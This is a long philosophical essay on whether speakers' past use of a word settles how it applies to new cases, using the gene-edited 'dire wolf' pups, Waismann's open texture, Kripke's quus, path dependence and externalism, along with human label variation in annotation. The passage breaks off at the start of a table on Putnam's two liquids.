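# Do people extend their concepts determinately to new cases?

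## What would count as a fact about how people extend a concept

People who have learned a word can apply it to things they weren't shown while learning it. A child who has met a few dogs will call the next one a dog, and adults will mostly agree. Philosophers, psychologists, linguists and lawyers ask whether anything settles what a word applies to, or what people would say it applies to, when a case differs from every case those people know.

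The dire wolf became such a case in April 2025. Colossal Biosciences, a biotechnology company, announced three living pups and said it had brought back the species, a large predator of the Americas that died out around 10,000 years ago. According to Scientific American's *Did Scientists Actually De-Extinct the Dire Wolf?*, the company's scientists had edited 20 sites on 14 gray wolf genes, without inserting any ancient genes directly. The edits affected fur, body size and skull shape. Beth Shapiro, the company's chief science officer, said the team was using a "morphological species concept", which sorts animals by physical form. Jacquelyn Gill, a paleoecologist at the University of Maine, called the result a genetically modified gray wolf, and said that she has more than 14 Neandertal genes herself but nobody would call her a Neandertal.

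Colossal Biosciences announced two more pups on December 1, 2026. Kluger's *Two New Dire Wolf Puppies Boost Colossal Biosciences' Quest to Bring Back the Species* (2026) calls them dire wolves without qualification. National Geographic's *What a New Litter of 'Dire Wolves' Reveals About the Future of De-Extinction* (2026), published the same day, puts the name in quotation marks in its headline. Nield's *Here's Why The Dire Wolf Really Wasn't Brought Back From Extinction* (2026) reports the argument of two scientists, Andrew Davinack and Charlotte Daniels, that a species is a continuous line of descent, so extinction ends it and a rebuilt genome cannot restart it. Colossal answers on its website that the pups are dire wolves, and points out that biologists can define a species by reproductive isolation, physical traits, ancestry or ecological role. Both sides agree on which genes changed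 but disagree about what the name covers, so more laboratory work would probably not end the argument.

### The terms

A concept is what a person uses to decide whether a word applies to something. Its extension is the set of things it applies to, and to extend a concept is to decide whether it applies to a new case. People use several kinds of information to do this. Shea (2024), in *Concepts*, lists typical features, remembered examples and small theories about causes, and adds that people draw on different ones on different occasions. Someone who goes by looks may call the pups dire wolves, while someone who goes by descent will not. The same person could go by looks one day and by descent another.

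A novel case is unlike those people have used or learned the concept on so far. A borderline case is one on which competent speakers who know the relevant facts hesitate or disagree. The pups are both, but a case can be one without being the other. A newly discovered beetle may look like no other and still be plainly a beetle. A man 1.8 meters tall is familiar, yet the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives him as a borderline case of "tall", one that no analysis of the concept and no investigation could settle. Disagreement that comes from not knowing the facts doesn't make a case borderline. For example, people disagree about whether penguins are heavy, but the psychologist Celeste Kidd remarked in Scientific American's *People Differ Widely in Their Understanding of Even a Simple Concept* that this is presumably because they have never lifted one.

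Vagueness is the lack of a sharp boundary along a familiar scale, such as height. The pups raise a different difficulty, closer to what the philosopher Friedrich Waismann called open texture. When scientists first described the dire wolf in the 1850s, they had no reason to decide whether a gene-edited animal would count as one.

An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to prefer some generalizations over others that fit the same examples. Any handful of examples fits many rules, so a learner without such a bias could not generalize to new cases. Thalmann and Schulz (2025) note that people prefer simple rules, learning straight-line relations faster than quadratic ones and tending to approximate a curve with a line. They also note that people differ in which features they take to be relevant. The more biases people share, the more likely they would be to give the same answer on a new case.

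### Four things "a fact" may mean

Someone who says there is a fact about whether the pups are dire wolves could be talking about the meaning of a word, individual speakers, a population, or how a discussion would end. Any one of these four claims can be true while the others are false.

The first kind of fact is about meaning, and the claim is that what a word means settles the case, whatever anyone says. Shea's example, from the philosopher Tyler Burge, is a person who believes that arthritis occurs in muscles. That person's concept still refers to inflammation of the joints, because facts outside the person's head help fix what it refers to, so the person is wrong. Muscles would still not get arthritis even if laypeople changed their answers from week to week, in no steady proportion, and still disagreed after hours of discussion. The argument from lineage is a claim of this kind about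 the dire wolf.

A claim about individual speakers concerns their dispositions, meaning what each would say about the case if asked under stated conditions. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) makes this idea usable by defining a person's "primary label" as the answer they would give most often if they judged the same item attentively many times, with no memory of earlier rounds. Each speaker's dispositions can be steady even when speakers disagree. For example, one speaker might always use a private cut-off of 178 cm for "tall", and another 183 cm. *Vagueness* (Égré, 2026) describes views on which such disagreement is permissible, so neither the word's meaning nor discussion need settle who is right. The share of people who call a man of 180 cm tall would also depend on who was asked, since a speaker's own height partly influences the judgment.

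The conditions people state for applying a concept matter. The Scientist's *Dire Wolf De-Extinction Debate Divides Scientists* quotes Shapiro as once saying that she would call an animal a dire wolf if it looked and acted like one. She later said, "Our animals are gray wolves," which Live Science used in a headline. She may have changed her mind, or she may have expressed the same view differently in different interviews. A company spokesperson at least tried to keep both descriptions, saying that the scientists had edited gray wolf cells and that those edits had brought back the dire wolf.

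A population can show a stable pattern even if its members do not. In 1907, as Égré recounts, the mathematician Émile Borel said that questions about whether "heap" applies are "badly put" if they demand a yes or no, and he proposed describing such words with probabilities. Égré's curve for "tall" gives the word a 50% chance of applying at 180 cm and about an 84% chance at 185 cm. Repeated surveys could produce the same curve even if every respondent near the middle decided on a whim. Nobody would then have a settled view about those cases, the meaning could leave them open, and there would be no reason to expect discussion to lead people to agree.

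People may converge after reflection or discussion even if their earlier judgments were unstable. A committee's members may waver and its votes may change between meetings, yet the members may still agree after a day's discussion on a ruling about a case that the word's meaning left open. But if separate committees reach opposite rulings, each has made a decision without finding out what people in general would conclude. Some disagreements may resist discussion altogether. Gordon and colleagues cite a study in which a definition of hate speech did little to improve agreement among people labeling examples for a dataset. They think much of the disagreement over what counts as harassment is likely irreducible. Twenty months of public argument over the dire wolf have not produced agreement either, though one side has a commercial interest in its answer.

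### Agreement, consistency and the 60–40 split

Researchers can measure some facts about how people extend a concept by asking them questions. Between-person agreement is how often two people give the same answer about the same case. Within-person consistency is how often one person gives the same answer when asked again later. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) connects these with reproducibility and stability, respectively, two kinds of reliability that the methodologist Klaus Krippendorff distinguished. Krippendorff also named accuracy, which is how far answers are from a given standard and makes sense only where someone has already settled the right answers.

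Suppose that a large group splits 60 to 40 on whether the pups are dire wolves, and that each person holds a fixed view and so gives the same answer every time. The chance that two people picked at random both say yes is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and the chance that both say no is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so they agree 52% of the time.

Now suppose that nobody has a view and everyone answers at random, with a 60% chance of yes. Two people still agree 52% of the time, by the same calculation. But each person's second answer is now independent of their first, so people repeat themselves only 52% of the time. Nobody can tell the two groups apart from one round of answers, however many people take part.

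Some groups fall in between. In the middle row of the table, five people in eight lean toward yes, three in eight lean toward no, and each person answers against their own leaning one time in ten.

| Group | Say yes in one round | Two people agree | A person repeats the answer | Best score for a predictor that knows only the case | Best score for a predictor that also knows each person's lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
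| Fixed views | 60% | 52% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Leans, with lapses | 60% | 52% | 82% | 60% | 90% |
| Random answers | 60% | 52% | 52% | 60% | 60% |

If each person says yes with probability q, q averages 0.6 across the group, and each answer is independent of the others given q, then two people agree 52% of the time, however q varies from person to person. People repeat their own answers at an average rate of 0.52 + 2 Var(q), where Var(q) is the variance, a measure of how much q differs between people. The variance is zero in the random group and 0.24, its maximum, in the fixed one. Estimating it requires asking the same people again. The psychometrician Louis Guttman made the broader point in 1945 that estimating reliability takes at least two trials, and that a single trial gives only lower bounds.

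Gordon and colleagues use the second round of answers to correct the split. If people depart from their usual answer to a yes-or-no question with probability p, their two answers differ with probability r = 2p − 2p², so p = (1 − √(1 − 2r))/2. In the fixed group, r is 0, so p is 0 and the 60–40 split is unchanged. In the random group, r is 0.48, so p is 0.4, and the correction turns the split into unanimity because everyone's usual answer, defined as their most frequent one, is yes. But it would be odd to say that all these people think the pups are dire wolves when each of them denies it two times in five. A person's usual answer is good evidence of a settled view only when p is small.

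On some tasks, real people seem closer to the fixed group. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters judged how similar pairs of responses were. They agreed only modestly about similarity of meaning, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.33 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). But their own judgments were highly consistent when they rated the same pairs again after a long delay and in reversed order. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) offers weaker evidence for the same picture. Its annotators judged how one sentence bears on the truth of another and could choose several labels, but chose just one in 83% of responses. Much of the variation therefore lay between people, though someone who firmly picks a single answer today might pick another next month.

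### The human ceiling

The human ceiling is the best score that any predictor of human answers could reach, given how much people differ. A predictor that must give one answer for the whole 60–40 group does best to say yes, which is right for about 60% of people. Two people in the group agree only 52% of the time. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) showed the same thing by simulation in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*. Two simulated annotators labeled 100 test cases with some randomness, and a model learned from 1,000 of their labels. The model matched the annotators with an average F1 of 0.67, where 1 is perfect, while the annotators matched each other at 0.58. Both annotators followed the same rule, so the result also holds for one person who answers twice. The model scores higher because it always gives the likelier answer, which people don't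 always do.

The ceiling can be low on contested questions. On a public dataset of comments that people had rated for toxicity, classifiers' reported scores reached 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Gordon and colleagues estimate that a classifier that always gave the majority's answer would score only 0.73 against individual people's usual answers. Such estimates go wrong if the same answers are used both to set the ceiling and to test the classifier. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) therefore splits each item's annotators into two groups, one for setting the ceiling and one for testing the classifier.

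This matters for models trained on human labels, because developers often merge several people's answers into one label and treat it as the truth. Plank (2022), in *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation*, thinks this assumption often makes no sense where language is involved. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) separates careless errors, which better instructions can reduce, from differences that come from people's beliefs and experience. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) traces a shift in the field toward modeling such differences directly. If people have no settled answer about a new case, a model trained on their labels may still give one, but the labels cannot make that answer correct.

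Several kinds of evidence bear on whether people have settled answers about new cases. Philosophical arguments address how much a concept's meaning can settle. Experiments that ask adults the same question twice test whether their answers are stable, and experiments in which children hear a new noun test how far learners share the same biases in extending it. Studies of written rules show how people divide over cases the drafters did not foresee. Courts and scientific bodies have had to rule on such cases, and their records show whether separate groups reached the same answer.

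## The argument that past use leaves new cases open

Friedrich Waismann, a former member of the Vienna Circle, gave the best-known argument that some new cases have no answer settled in advance. He introduced the idea of open texture in *Verifiability* (1945, reprinted in 1968). His German phrase for it meant "porosity of concepts", and the logician William Kneale suggested the English name.

### The cat next door

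Waismann argued against verificationism, the view that the meaning of a statement is the method of checking whether it is true. Some of its supporters held that any statement about a physical object can be translated into statements about what someone would see, hear or feel. "There is a cat next door" would then mean that anyone who went next door would have certain experiences. If the translation were complete, having all those experiences would prove the statement true.

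Waismann asked what the list of experiences would have to contain. Shapiro and Roberts (2019) quote his example in *Open Texture and Analyticity*. Someone goes next door, sees a cat, strokes it and gets it to purr. Later the animal grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. The observer could call it a member of a new species or a cat with extraordinary properties, and none of the earlier checks favors one description over the other.

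Waismann's second example was gold. Chemists could identify it by its spectrum, the characteristic lines of light it emits, so the word seemed to have an exact definition. Waismann imagined a substance that looked like gold and passed every chemical test for it, but gave off a new kind of radiation. He granted that such things do not happen, but argued that they could, and that chemists might then have to change their definition. On his account, people define gold only well enough for their purposes, by contrast with things they might confuse it with, such as alloys, so their definition rules out only the doubts they thought of. Chemists now go by atomic number, which would settle Waismann's case, because a substance whose atoms all have 79 protons is gold whatever it radiates. He would then need a stranger example, perhaps a substance whose atoms had 79 protons on some days and 78 on others.

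Ogleznev (2022), in *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument and Definability of Empirical Concepts*, sets out the reasoning in two steps: people cannot finish verifying a statement about a cat because they cannot finish defining "cat", and they cannot finish defining it because there is always another detail to add to a description of cats. Waismann thought the lengths of a triangle's three sides, by contrast, complete its description, since any further claim about its shape either follows from them or contradicts them. Margalit, in *Open Texture*, gives the conclusion that Waismann wanted: if people cannot conclusively verify ordinary empirical statements, then conclusive verifiability cannot be the test of whether a statement is meaningful. Although, as Margalit adds, nobody defends complete verificationism any more, the argument still matters because of what it implies about words.

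Verification can also fail for a reason other than open texture. Waismann's example was Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Nobody can check all the even numbers, but each check has a definite result because it is clear what counts as even or prime. With the giant cat, even a single check may have no definite result.

### Shapiro's definition, and the trouble with vagueness

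Stewart Shapiro, a philosopher of mathematics, has turned Waismann's idea into a definition that does not mention verification. According to Shapiro (2025), in *Semantic indeterminacy, concept sharpening, and set theories*, a predicate P (an expression such as "is a cat") has open texture if there could be an object *a* that meets two conditions:

- neither the established use of P nor the non-linguistic facts determine that P applies to *a*;
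- nothing determines that P fails to apply to *a* either.

Established use includes both the ways people have applied the word and their attempts to stipulate its meaning. The object that established use leaves unsettled only has to be possible, so "cat" has open texture even if no cat ever grows gigantic. A word could have open texture even if established use settles whether it applies to everything that actually exists. Sometimes the possible case actually arises, as it did for "mother" when one woman could supply the egg and another carry the child.

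Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. He wrote that people already waver in using vague words such as "heap" and "pink", but not in using "gold". He also thought that more accurate rules could remedy vagueness but not open texture. Shapiro and Roberts illustrate the remedy with an agreement to call a man tall if his height is at least 1.835 meters. The agreement works because everyone knew beforehand which men were unclear cases. Nobody can do the same for "cat", because nobody knows what the next unclear case will be.

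Shapiro admits that his definition does not separate open texture from vagueness, at least on some views of vagueness, including one he has defended. If neither usage nor the facts determine whether a man of 1.8 meters is tall, then "tall" meets the definition of open texture without any strange case, such as a giant cat. Shapiro instead distinguishes the two by how the cases arise. Cases typical of open texture arise unexpectedly, in a thought experiment or when people use a word in new surroundings, and he relies on examples to show the difference. He remarks that the term "open texture" itself has open texture. Shapiro and Roberts do not take a position on whether open texture is a kind of vagueness or vagueness a kind of open texture. They also warn against calling every sort of indeterminacy "vague", since some philosophers think that vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can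 locate.

Waismann described open texture as something like the possibility of vagueness. Ogleznev takes this to mean that open texture is a permanent feature of a concept that can produce vagueness whenever circumstances change. A word that could become vague need not be vague yet, much as someone who could make a mistake need not have made one. So "gold" is not vague now, but it would become vague if the strange substance turned up. Chemists could then remove that vagueness with a new rule, but further vagueness would still be possible.

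How researchers can predict what people will say about a case depends on how the case arises. They can ask thousands of people whether men of 180 cm are tall and plot the answers on a curve. For an unexpected case, they have only earlier answers about cases that resemble it in some respects and not in others.

### What is unsettled and what is merely unknown

Waismann begins the story of the cat by asking whether someone who has seen and stroked the animal can be absolutely sure that it is a cat, and ends by asking what to call it. Ben-Yami (2025), in *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture*, criticizes him for not properly separating these epistemic and semantic questions. An observer who suspects that the cat is a robot lacks a fact, and could get it by looking inside. But an observer who knows the animal's whole history, including its growth to the size of a house, may have every relevant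 fact and still not know what to call it. Only the second case fits Shapiro's definition. The gold example has the same weakness, because chemists who detected a new radiation would first look for its cause, and what they found might leave no doubt about whether to call the substance gold.

J. L. Austin, an Oxford philosopher who wrote about the same problem at around the same time, focused more on the semantic question. According to Ogleznev, Austin imagined that people make sure a bird is a real goldfinch, and it later explodes or quotes Virginia Woolf. Austin thought they would not know what to say, rather than say they had been wrong to call it a goldfinch.

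Ben-Yami traces Waismann's idea to Ludwig Wittgenstein, whose drafts Waismann had read, and prefers Wittgenstein's version. In section 80 of the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein imagines going to fetch a chair and seeing it vanish. One would naturally conclude that the chair was an illusion. Then it comes back, solid to the touch, which suggests that the chair was real and its disappearance was the illusion. Then it vanishes again. Wittgenstein asks whether people have rules ready for deciding if "chair" covers such a thing. They do not, and nothing they later discovered about the object would show that they had had a rule all along. They still use the word without difficulty, and Wittgenstein did not think the missing rules deprived it of meaning.

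Shapiro and Roberts reach a similar view by distinguishing clarity from precision. A word is clear if it is defined well enough for the situations where people use it, and precise if its extension is determinate in every possible situation. They argue that communication needs only clarity, and that precise words may exist only in rigorously defined mathematics.

Ben-Yami also complains that Waismann seems to think only definitions can draw boundaries. If Ben-Yami is right, this limits what the argument can prove. Waismann's two steps support the conclusion that nobody can define an empirical word in a way that rules out every later doubt. But few people learned "cat" from a definition. Remembered examples, shared habits of generalizing or the biology of cats might settle cases that no written definition covers.

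The argument also does not prove that some cases have no answer. Someone can always add a detail to the description of a cat, but it does not follow that any such detail would leave it unclear whether the animal is a cat. Most details, such as the length of its whiskers, would make no difference. Waismann illustrates cases with no answer using the giant cat and the revived cat, but these persuade only readers who share his hesitation. The argument does prove a limit on definitions, and with it the failure of conclusive verification, but it gives no idea of how common cases with no answer are.

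### Kripke's skeptic

Saul Kripke, an American philosopher, developed a more radical argument out of Wittgenstein's remarks on following a rule. It needs no strange objects, and it applies to habits and examples as much as to definitions. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), he supposed that someone who can add has never yet dealt with a number as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, this person answers 125. A skeptic objects that the person's past use of "plus" may have stood for another function, "quus":

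- x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57;
- x quus y = 5, otherwise.

Every sum the person has done fits both addition and quus. If the word meant quus in that past use, the correct answer now is 5. The skeptic asks which fact about the person makes 125 correct instead. Saying that the person learned a general method, such as counting two heaps together, doesn't answer the skeptic, because the person has also "counted" only finitely many heaps, and the skeptic can reinterpret that word in the same way.

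Kripke raised three objections to the natural reply that the person was already disposed to answer 125 before anyone asked. First, dispositions are finite, since some numbers are too long for anyone to take in before dying. Second, people are disposed to make mistakes. If dispositions determined meaning, someone who regularly forgets to carry would mean some function other than addition, and their wrong answers would be right for that function. Third, knowing what a person is disposed to say doesn't settle what they should say, which was the question. A defender can appeal to what people would say if they had unlimited memory and made no mistakes. Kripke answered that nobody knows what people with such altered brains would say, and that nobody can identify the mistakes without already knowing which function the person meant.

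Waismann's cases have much the same structure as Kripke's sum, 68 + 57, except that people hesitate over Waismann's cases and not over the sum. Everything that people have called a cat so far fits both the rule "cats, whatever their size" and the rule "cats, so long as they stay small". Both rules seem natural, which may be why the giant cat is puzzling. In Kripke's case, only plus seems natural to anyone, so people share a strong inductive bias toward it. Kripke's skeptic can accept that this bias explains people's answer while denying that it makes the answer correct.

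The argument therefore threatens facts about meaning but not facts about what people say. People who can add will answer 125 when asked for 68 + 57, agree with one another, and give the same answer next month. Shapiro and Roberts think that open texture gives no reason for a general skepticism about meaning like that of Kripke's Wittgenstein, unless one insists that meaning and the facts must determine a word's extension in every circumstance. Giving up that demand resolves the case of the giant cat, but it helps less with 68 + 57 because that is an ordinary sum.

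### Druids and airplanes

Even if dispositions cannot make an answer correct, they might still let someone predict it. Mark Wilson's 1982 article *Predicate Meets Property* describes a case in which the prediction depends on the order of events. A tribe of druids on an isolated island has never seen an aircraft. They call an airplane a bird if they first see it flying, but a house if they first find it crashed on the ground.

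Jackman (1999), in *We Live Forwards but Understand Backwards*, adapts the story and explains how each outcome could happen. On his island, all birds fly and nothing else does, and the druids call these creatures "aves". They believe equally firmly that only aves can fly and that all aves are alive. A druid named Edwin sees a plane overhead and calls it an ave because it flies. When it lands and turns out not to be alive, he already counts it as an ave, so he gives up the belief that all aves are alive. "Ave" then means a flying thing. If he had first seen the plane on the ground, he would have classed it as lifeless and so not an ave. When he saw it take off, he would have given up the belief that only aves can fly, and "ave" would have meant a bird.

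In both histories, Edwin ends up knowing that planes fly and are not alive, and he thinks he has always meant the same thing by "ave". He applies the word differently in the two histories because he learned the facts in a different order, which is what path dependence means. More information would not make the two Edwins agree.

Jackman thinks the order of events can affect what a word means only within limits. He calls a consistent set of beliefs and applications an equilibrium, and says that speakers can reach one without changing the subject if it keeps enough of what they firmly held and no rival keeps significantly more. The two outcomes for "ave" are about equal by this measure. An outcome in which sparrows stopped being aves would keep significantly less, so sparrows stay aves whatever the plane does. Path dependence is therefore a problem in cases where a speaker's commitments conflict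 and are about equally strong. The dire wolf pups may be such a case for people who had always assumed that looks and ancestry go together.

Suppose a researcher surveys the druids, showing half of them a plane in flight and the other half a plane on the ground, and later lets everyone see both. If Jackman is right, the druids will split evenly, and each will give the same answer a month later. Their results will look like those of a group with fixed views. But before the first plane arrived, no druid had a view about planes, only a disposition to say yes after one kind of first encounter and no after another. Consistency after a first encounter is therefore weak evidence that the concept had already settled the case.

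Jackman's real example is "Grant's zebra", a name given around 1820 to a zebra native to Kenya. A few years later, "Chapman's zebra" was applied to a different-looking type in what is now Zimbabwe. Naturalists later found that the two interbreed near the Zambezi and shade into each other, as races of a single species. Jackman thinks that if they had explored the Zambezi first, they would probably have used "Grant's zebra" for the whole species. He concludes that later usage helps to fix what earlier speakers meant. If the future was open in 1820, the name's meaning was unsettled then, though it is settled now that the name always meant the Kenyan race.

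*Do Semantics Properties Involve the Future?*, an unsigned manuscript, rejects this conclusion. It argues that Edwin could be right about having always meant the same thing only if he already had a standing belief that allowed for events he could not foresee. It also questions the story itself, since Edwin might well withdraw the word "ave", or not know what to call the thing, once he walked up to the plane and found it lifeless. If most people would react in either of these ways, first impressions would matter less than Wilson and Jackman suppose. Experiments could test this by changing the order in which people learn facts about a new object.

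### Polyhedra and computable functions

Waismann exempted mathematics, whose concepts he thought were "closed". If he was right, mathematicians at least would have words whose application is settled in every case. Shapiro first questions this for the word "triangle". In a space whose curvature varies from place to place, it may be unclear what counts as a straight line, and so which figures have three straight sides. "Euclidean triangle" is a better candidate for a closed term, but someone had to think of non-Euclidean spaces before adding the restriction.

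His main example comes from *Proofs and Refutations* (1976), in which the philosopher Imre Lakatos retold the history of a theorem as a classroom dialogue. The theorem, which goes back to Leonhard Euler, is about polyhedra, solids with flat faces. It relates the numbers of vertices (V), edges (E) and faces (F):

V − E + F = 2

The teacher offers a proof. The teacher imagines that the polyhedron is hollow and made of thin rubber, cuts out one face, and stretches the rest flat. The teacher then draws diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so V − E + F stays the same. Next, the teacher removes triangles from the outside in, again without changing V − E + F, until only one is left. That triangle has three vertices, three edges and one face, which gives 1, and restoring the missing face gives 2.

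The students reply with solids for which the formula fails. Counting for some of them gives:

| Solid | V | E | F | V − E + F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 8 | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| Cube with a cube-shaped pit in one face | 16 | 24 | 11 | 3 |
| Cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside | 16 | 24 | 12 | 4 |
| Square picture frame with mitered corners | 16 | 32 | 16 | 0 |

Each of these solids breaks an assumption in the proof. Even with one face removed, for instance, the picture frame will not lie flat unless some faces overlap. Some students call such solids monsters and deny that they are polyhedra. Others restrict the theorem to simple convex solids, or accept that it is false and look for a more general one that also covers the frame.

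Shapiro argues that before these cases came up, it was not determinate whether a picture frame was a polyhedron. Euclid and his successors had proved theorems about polyhedra without a definition that included or excluded picture frames. The later disagreement alone does not establish Shapiro's claim, since one side could have been mistaken about a concept that was determinate all along. Shapiro's better evidence is that there was nothing in the earlier practice for either side to be mistaken about, and that both ways of extending the concept were fruitful.

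"Computable" is a more recent case. In the 1930s logicians began to define which functions a person or machine could calculate by following a fixed procedure. Shapiro thinks the ordinary notion did not settle whether practical limits mattered. The values of the Ackermann function, for example, grow so fast that nobody could write them out even for some small inputs, though a simple procedure would produce them given unlimited time and space.

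The notion of computability also did not settle what to say about partial functions, which have no value for some inputs. On the definition now standard, a procedure computes a partial function if it gives the value where there is one and gives no output where there is none, typically by running forever. Alex Oliver and Timothy Smiley argued in 2013 that this is wrong, and that the procedure must also register that there is no value. The two definitions give different results for the function that is 0 for every computer program that eventually stops and has no value for the rest. Under the standard definition it is computable, because a procedure can run the program and output 0 if it stops. Under Oliver and Smiley's it is not, because a procedure that registered every missing value would detect every program that runs forever, and Alan Turing proved that no procedure can do that.

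Shapiro thinks nothing mathematicians had said or done by the 1930s favored either account. They adopted the standard one because it was fruitful, and "computable" is now arguably closed. Waismann was therefore wrong to treat mathematical concepts as closed from the start, but mathematicians do seem able to close them, which he thought impossible for words like "cat" and "gold". Shapiro holds that a community closes a concept by choosing a definition. Following Waismann, he also thinks there may be no fact about whether that definition preserves the old meaning, because "same meaning" is too blurred to apply across such a change.

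Choices also arise where past use supports conflicting answers, as with Edwin's beliefs about aves. For finite collections, two principles about size agree: a whole is larger than any of its parts, and two collections are the same size if their members pair off exactly. For infinite collections they conflict. The even numbers are only part of the whole numbers, but the two collections pair off exactly, 1 with 2, 2 with 4, 3 with 6 and so on. Mathematicians since Georg Cantor have kept the pairing principle and dropped the other. In 2009 the philosopher Paolo Mancosu showed that a consistent theory can do the opposite, though Shapiro finds it much less elegant.

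## Arguments that there is an answer all the same

Many philosophers think that established use and the facts outside language settle far more cases than Waismann supposed, and one influential view is that they settle all of them. The arguments appeal to things as different as the chemistry of water and the laws of logic, and most would not help anyone predict what people will say.

### The hidden nature of the samples

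In the early 1970s Kripke and another American philosopher, Hilary Putnam, attacked the idea that a word applies to whatever fits the description its users have in mind. Devitt and Porter (2021), in *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms*, recount Kripke's example of tigers, which people think of as large, four-legged, striped cats. Suppose people discover that this appearance is an optical illusion, and the animals have three legs and no stripes. The description would then fit nothing, but Kripke thought the animals would still be tigers.

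Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where a liquid looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst but is a compound he called XYZ instead of H2O. He concluded that this liquid is not water. On his account, people attach the word "water" to samples, such as the liquid in their own rivers, and the word then applies to whatever is the same liquid as most of those samples. Sameness depends on composition, so the word already did not apply to XYZ in 1750, when no chemist could have told the two apart. This is a form of externalism, the view that facts outside speakers' heads help fix what their words refer to.

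The samples for "dire wolf" are fossils. If common descent makes animals the same kind, Colossal's pups are not dire wolves, because they come from gray wolf cells. On that view, the term already excluded any such animal long before anyone thought of editing genes.

But the fossils are also samples of mammals, of carnivores and of animals with a certain skull, so something other than the fossils has to select one kind and one way of being the same kind. *From Naturalness to Materiality* points out that many scientific kinds lack structural essences and that scientists classify partly according to their aims. Putnam did not insist on a hidden structure either. Martí, in *The Semantics of Natural Kind Terms*, quotes his remark that if the samples of water had shared nothing important except their superficial features, having enough of those features would have made something water. *Externalism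 without Essentialism* argues that Putnam later undermined his own verdict on Twin Earth by giving up Kripke's belief in essences. Raatikainen (2021), in *Natural kind terms again*, defends the theory against the charge that it needs microscopic essences, and thinks its prospects are better than critics suppose.

Even if Putnam is right, his conclusion is only about what words mean, not about how people would apply them. Everyone in 1750 would always have called XYZ "water", and on his view they would all have been wrong.

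### More natural meanings

In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), David Lewis offered a way to choose between candidate meanings for a word. He agreed that any record of how a word is used fits endlessly many candidates. But he held that some properties are more natural than others, because the things that share them really resemble each other. He took the properties of fundamental physics, such as mass and charge, to be perfectly natural, and ranked other properties roughly by how long a chain of definitions connects them to these. On his view, a word means the candidate that best combines naturalness with fit to the word's use, even if speakers don't know which candidate that is.

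Lewis applied this to Kripke's sum. Quus is less natural than addition because its definition needs an extra clause, so "plus" means addition. Waismann's gold case is also fairly easy to settle this way, since having 79 protons is a more natural property than having 79 protons and giving off no unexpected radiation.

"Dire wolf" could mean an animal of a certain descent or an animal of a certain form, and neither meaning is obviously more natural. D'Ambrosio has the same difficulty with "manipulation" in *Clouds and conceptual analysis*. Some definitions require manipulation to be intentional and others do not, and he admits he has no idea which property is more natural. Appeals to naturalness are therefore best at ruling out candidates like quus, which nobody was inclined to accept, and least useful where people actually disagree.

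Lewis's argument, too, establishes only a fact about meaning. It would help predict what people say if their inductive biases favored the properties he calls natural, but that claim needs its own evidence.

### Boundaries that nobody can find

Timothy Williamson, a British philosopher, defends a bolder view in *Vagueness* (1994). Epistemicism holds that every vague word has a sharp boundary and that nobody can know where it is. His main argument starts from two principles about truth:

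- "He is tall" is true if and only if he is tall.
- "He is tall" is false if and only if he is not tall.

Suppose that the sentence is neither true nor false of a man of 180 cm. By the first principle, since the sentence is not true, he is not tall. By the second, since it is not false, it is not the case that he is not tall. These conclusions contradict each other, so the sentence must be either true or false. The same goes for every other height, so in a line of men, each a millimeter shorter than the last, some tall man must stand next to one who is not tall.

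Williamson argues that people don't know where the boundary of "tall" lies because of how it depends on use. If English speakers had used the word very slightly differently, the boundary would have been a millimeter higher or lower, but nobody's judgment about where it lay would have changed to match. So anyone who named the right height would have been right by luck and would not have known where the boundary was.

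To apply this to the pups, imagine a line of animals that begins with a gray wolf. Each animal has one more genetic edit than the one before, and the last has the complete genome of an ancient dire wolf. If the name "dire wolf" depends on genome, a single edit somewhere in the line produces the first dire wolf, and Colossal's pups fall on one side of that point or the other. If the name depends on descent, none of the animals is a dire wolf. The argument implies that there is an answer in either case, but it doesn't show how to find it.

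Many philosophers cannot believe that people's use of "tall" fixes a line to the millimeter when no speaker ever drew one. Williamson replies that meaning depends on use in ways too complicated for anyone to trace, but this doesn't explain how use fixes the supposed line. Opponents can also accept his logic but point out that, as he himself specifies, his principle covers only utterances that say something is the case. Someone who sides with Wittgenstein about the vanishing chair could hold that "that is a chair" no longer says anything definite, so the principle doesn't apply to it.

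This fact would also be about meaning, and it would be even less useful for prediction than Putnam's, because chemists could find out what water consists of, but on Williamson's theory no one can ever find out where the boundaries are. His theory also doesn't imply that the boundary for "tall" is the height at which half of speakers would call someone tall.

### Usage that comes later

Jackman's temporal externalism holds that later usage helps to fix what earlier speakers meant. It relies on the fact that speakers, like Edwin the druid, take a settled usage to be what they meant all along. On this view, Jacquelyn Gill was wrong in 2025 to call the pups gray wolves if biologists in 2050 all apply "dire wolf" to engineered animals of the right form, and right if they all refuse to.

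One difficulty is that the outcome may depend on accidents, such as which company wins a lawsuit or which museum labels its exhibit first. Two communities with identical histories up to 2025 could settle on opposite usages, so the same sentence, spoken in the same circumstances, would have been true in one and false in the other. Jackman's limits on path dependence allow both outcomes. Temporal externalism treats the way a discussion ends as a fact about meaning, but it gives no reason to expect that a second discussion would end the same way. People who want to know in 2025 what to call the pups also cannot find out how biologists will use the word in 2050.

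### Verdicts on fully described cases

The Australian philosophers Frank Jackson and David Chalmers look to speakers themselves. They concede that hardly anyone can define "water". But they argue, most fully in *Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation* (2001), that a competent speaker who had a full description of the world could say what in it was water. The speaker's concept consists in these conditional verdicts more than in any definition. For Putnam's two liquids, they are:

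| What the speaker's own rivers turn out to hold | Is H2O water? | Is XYZ water? |
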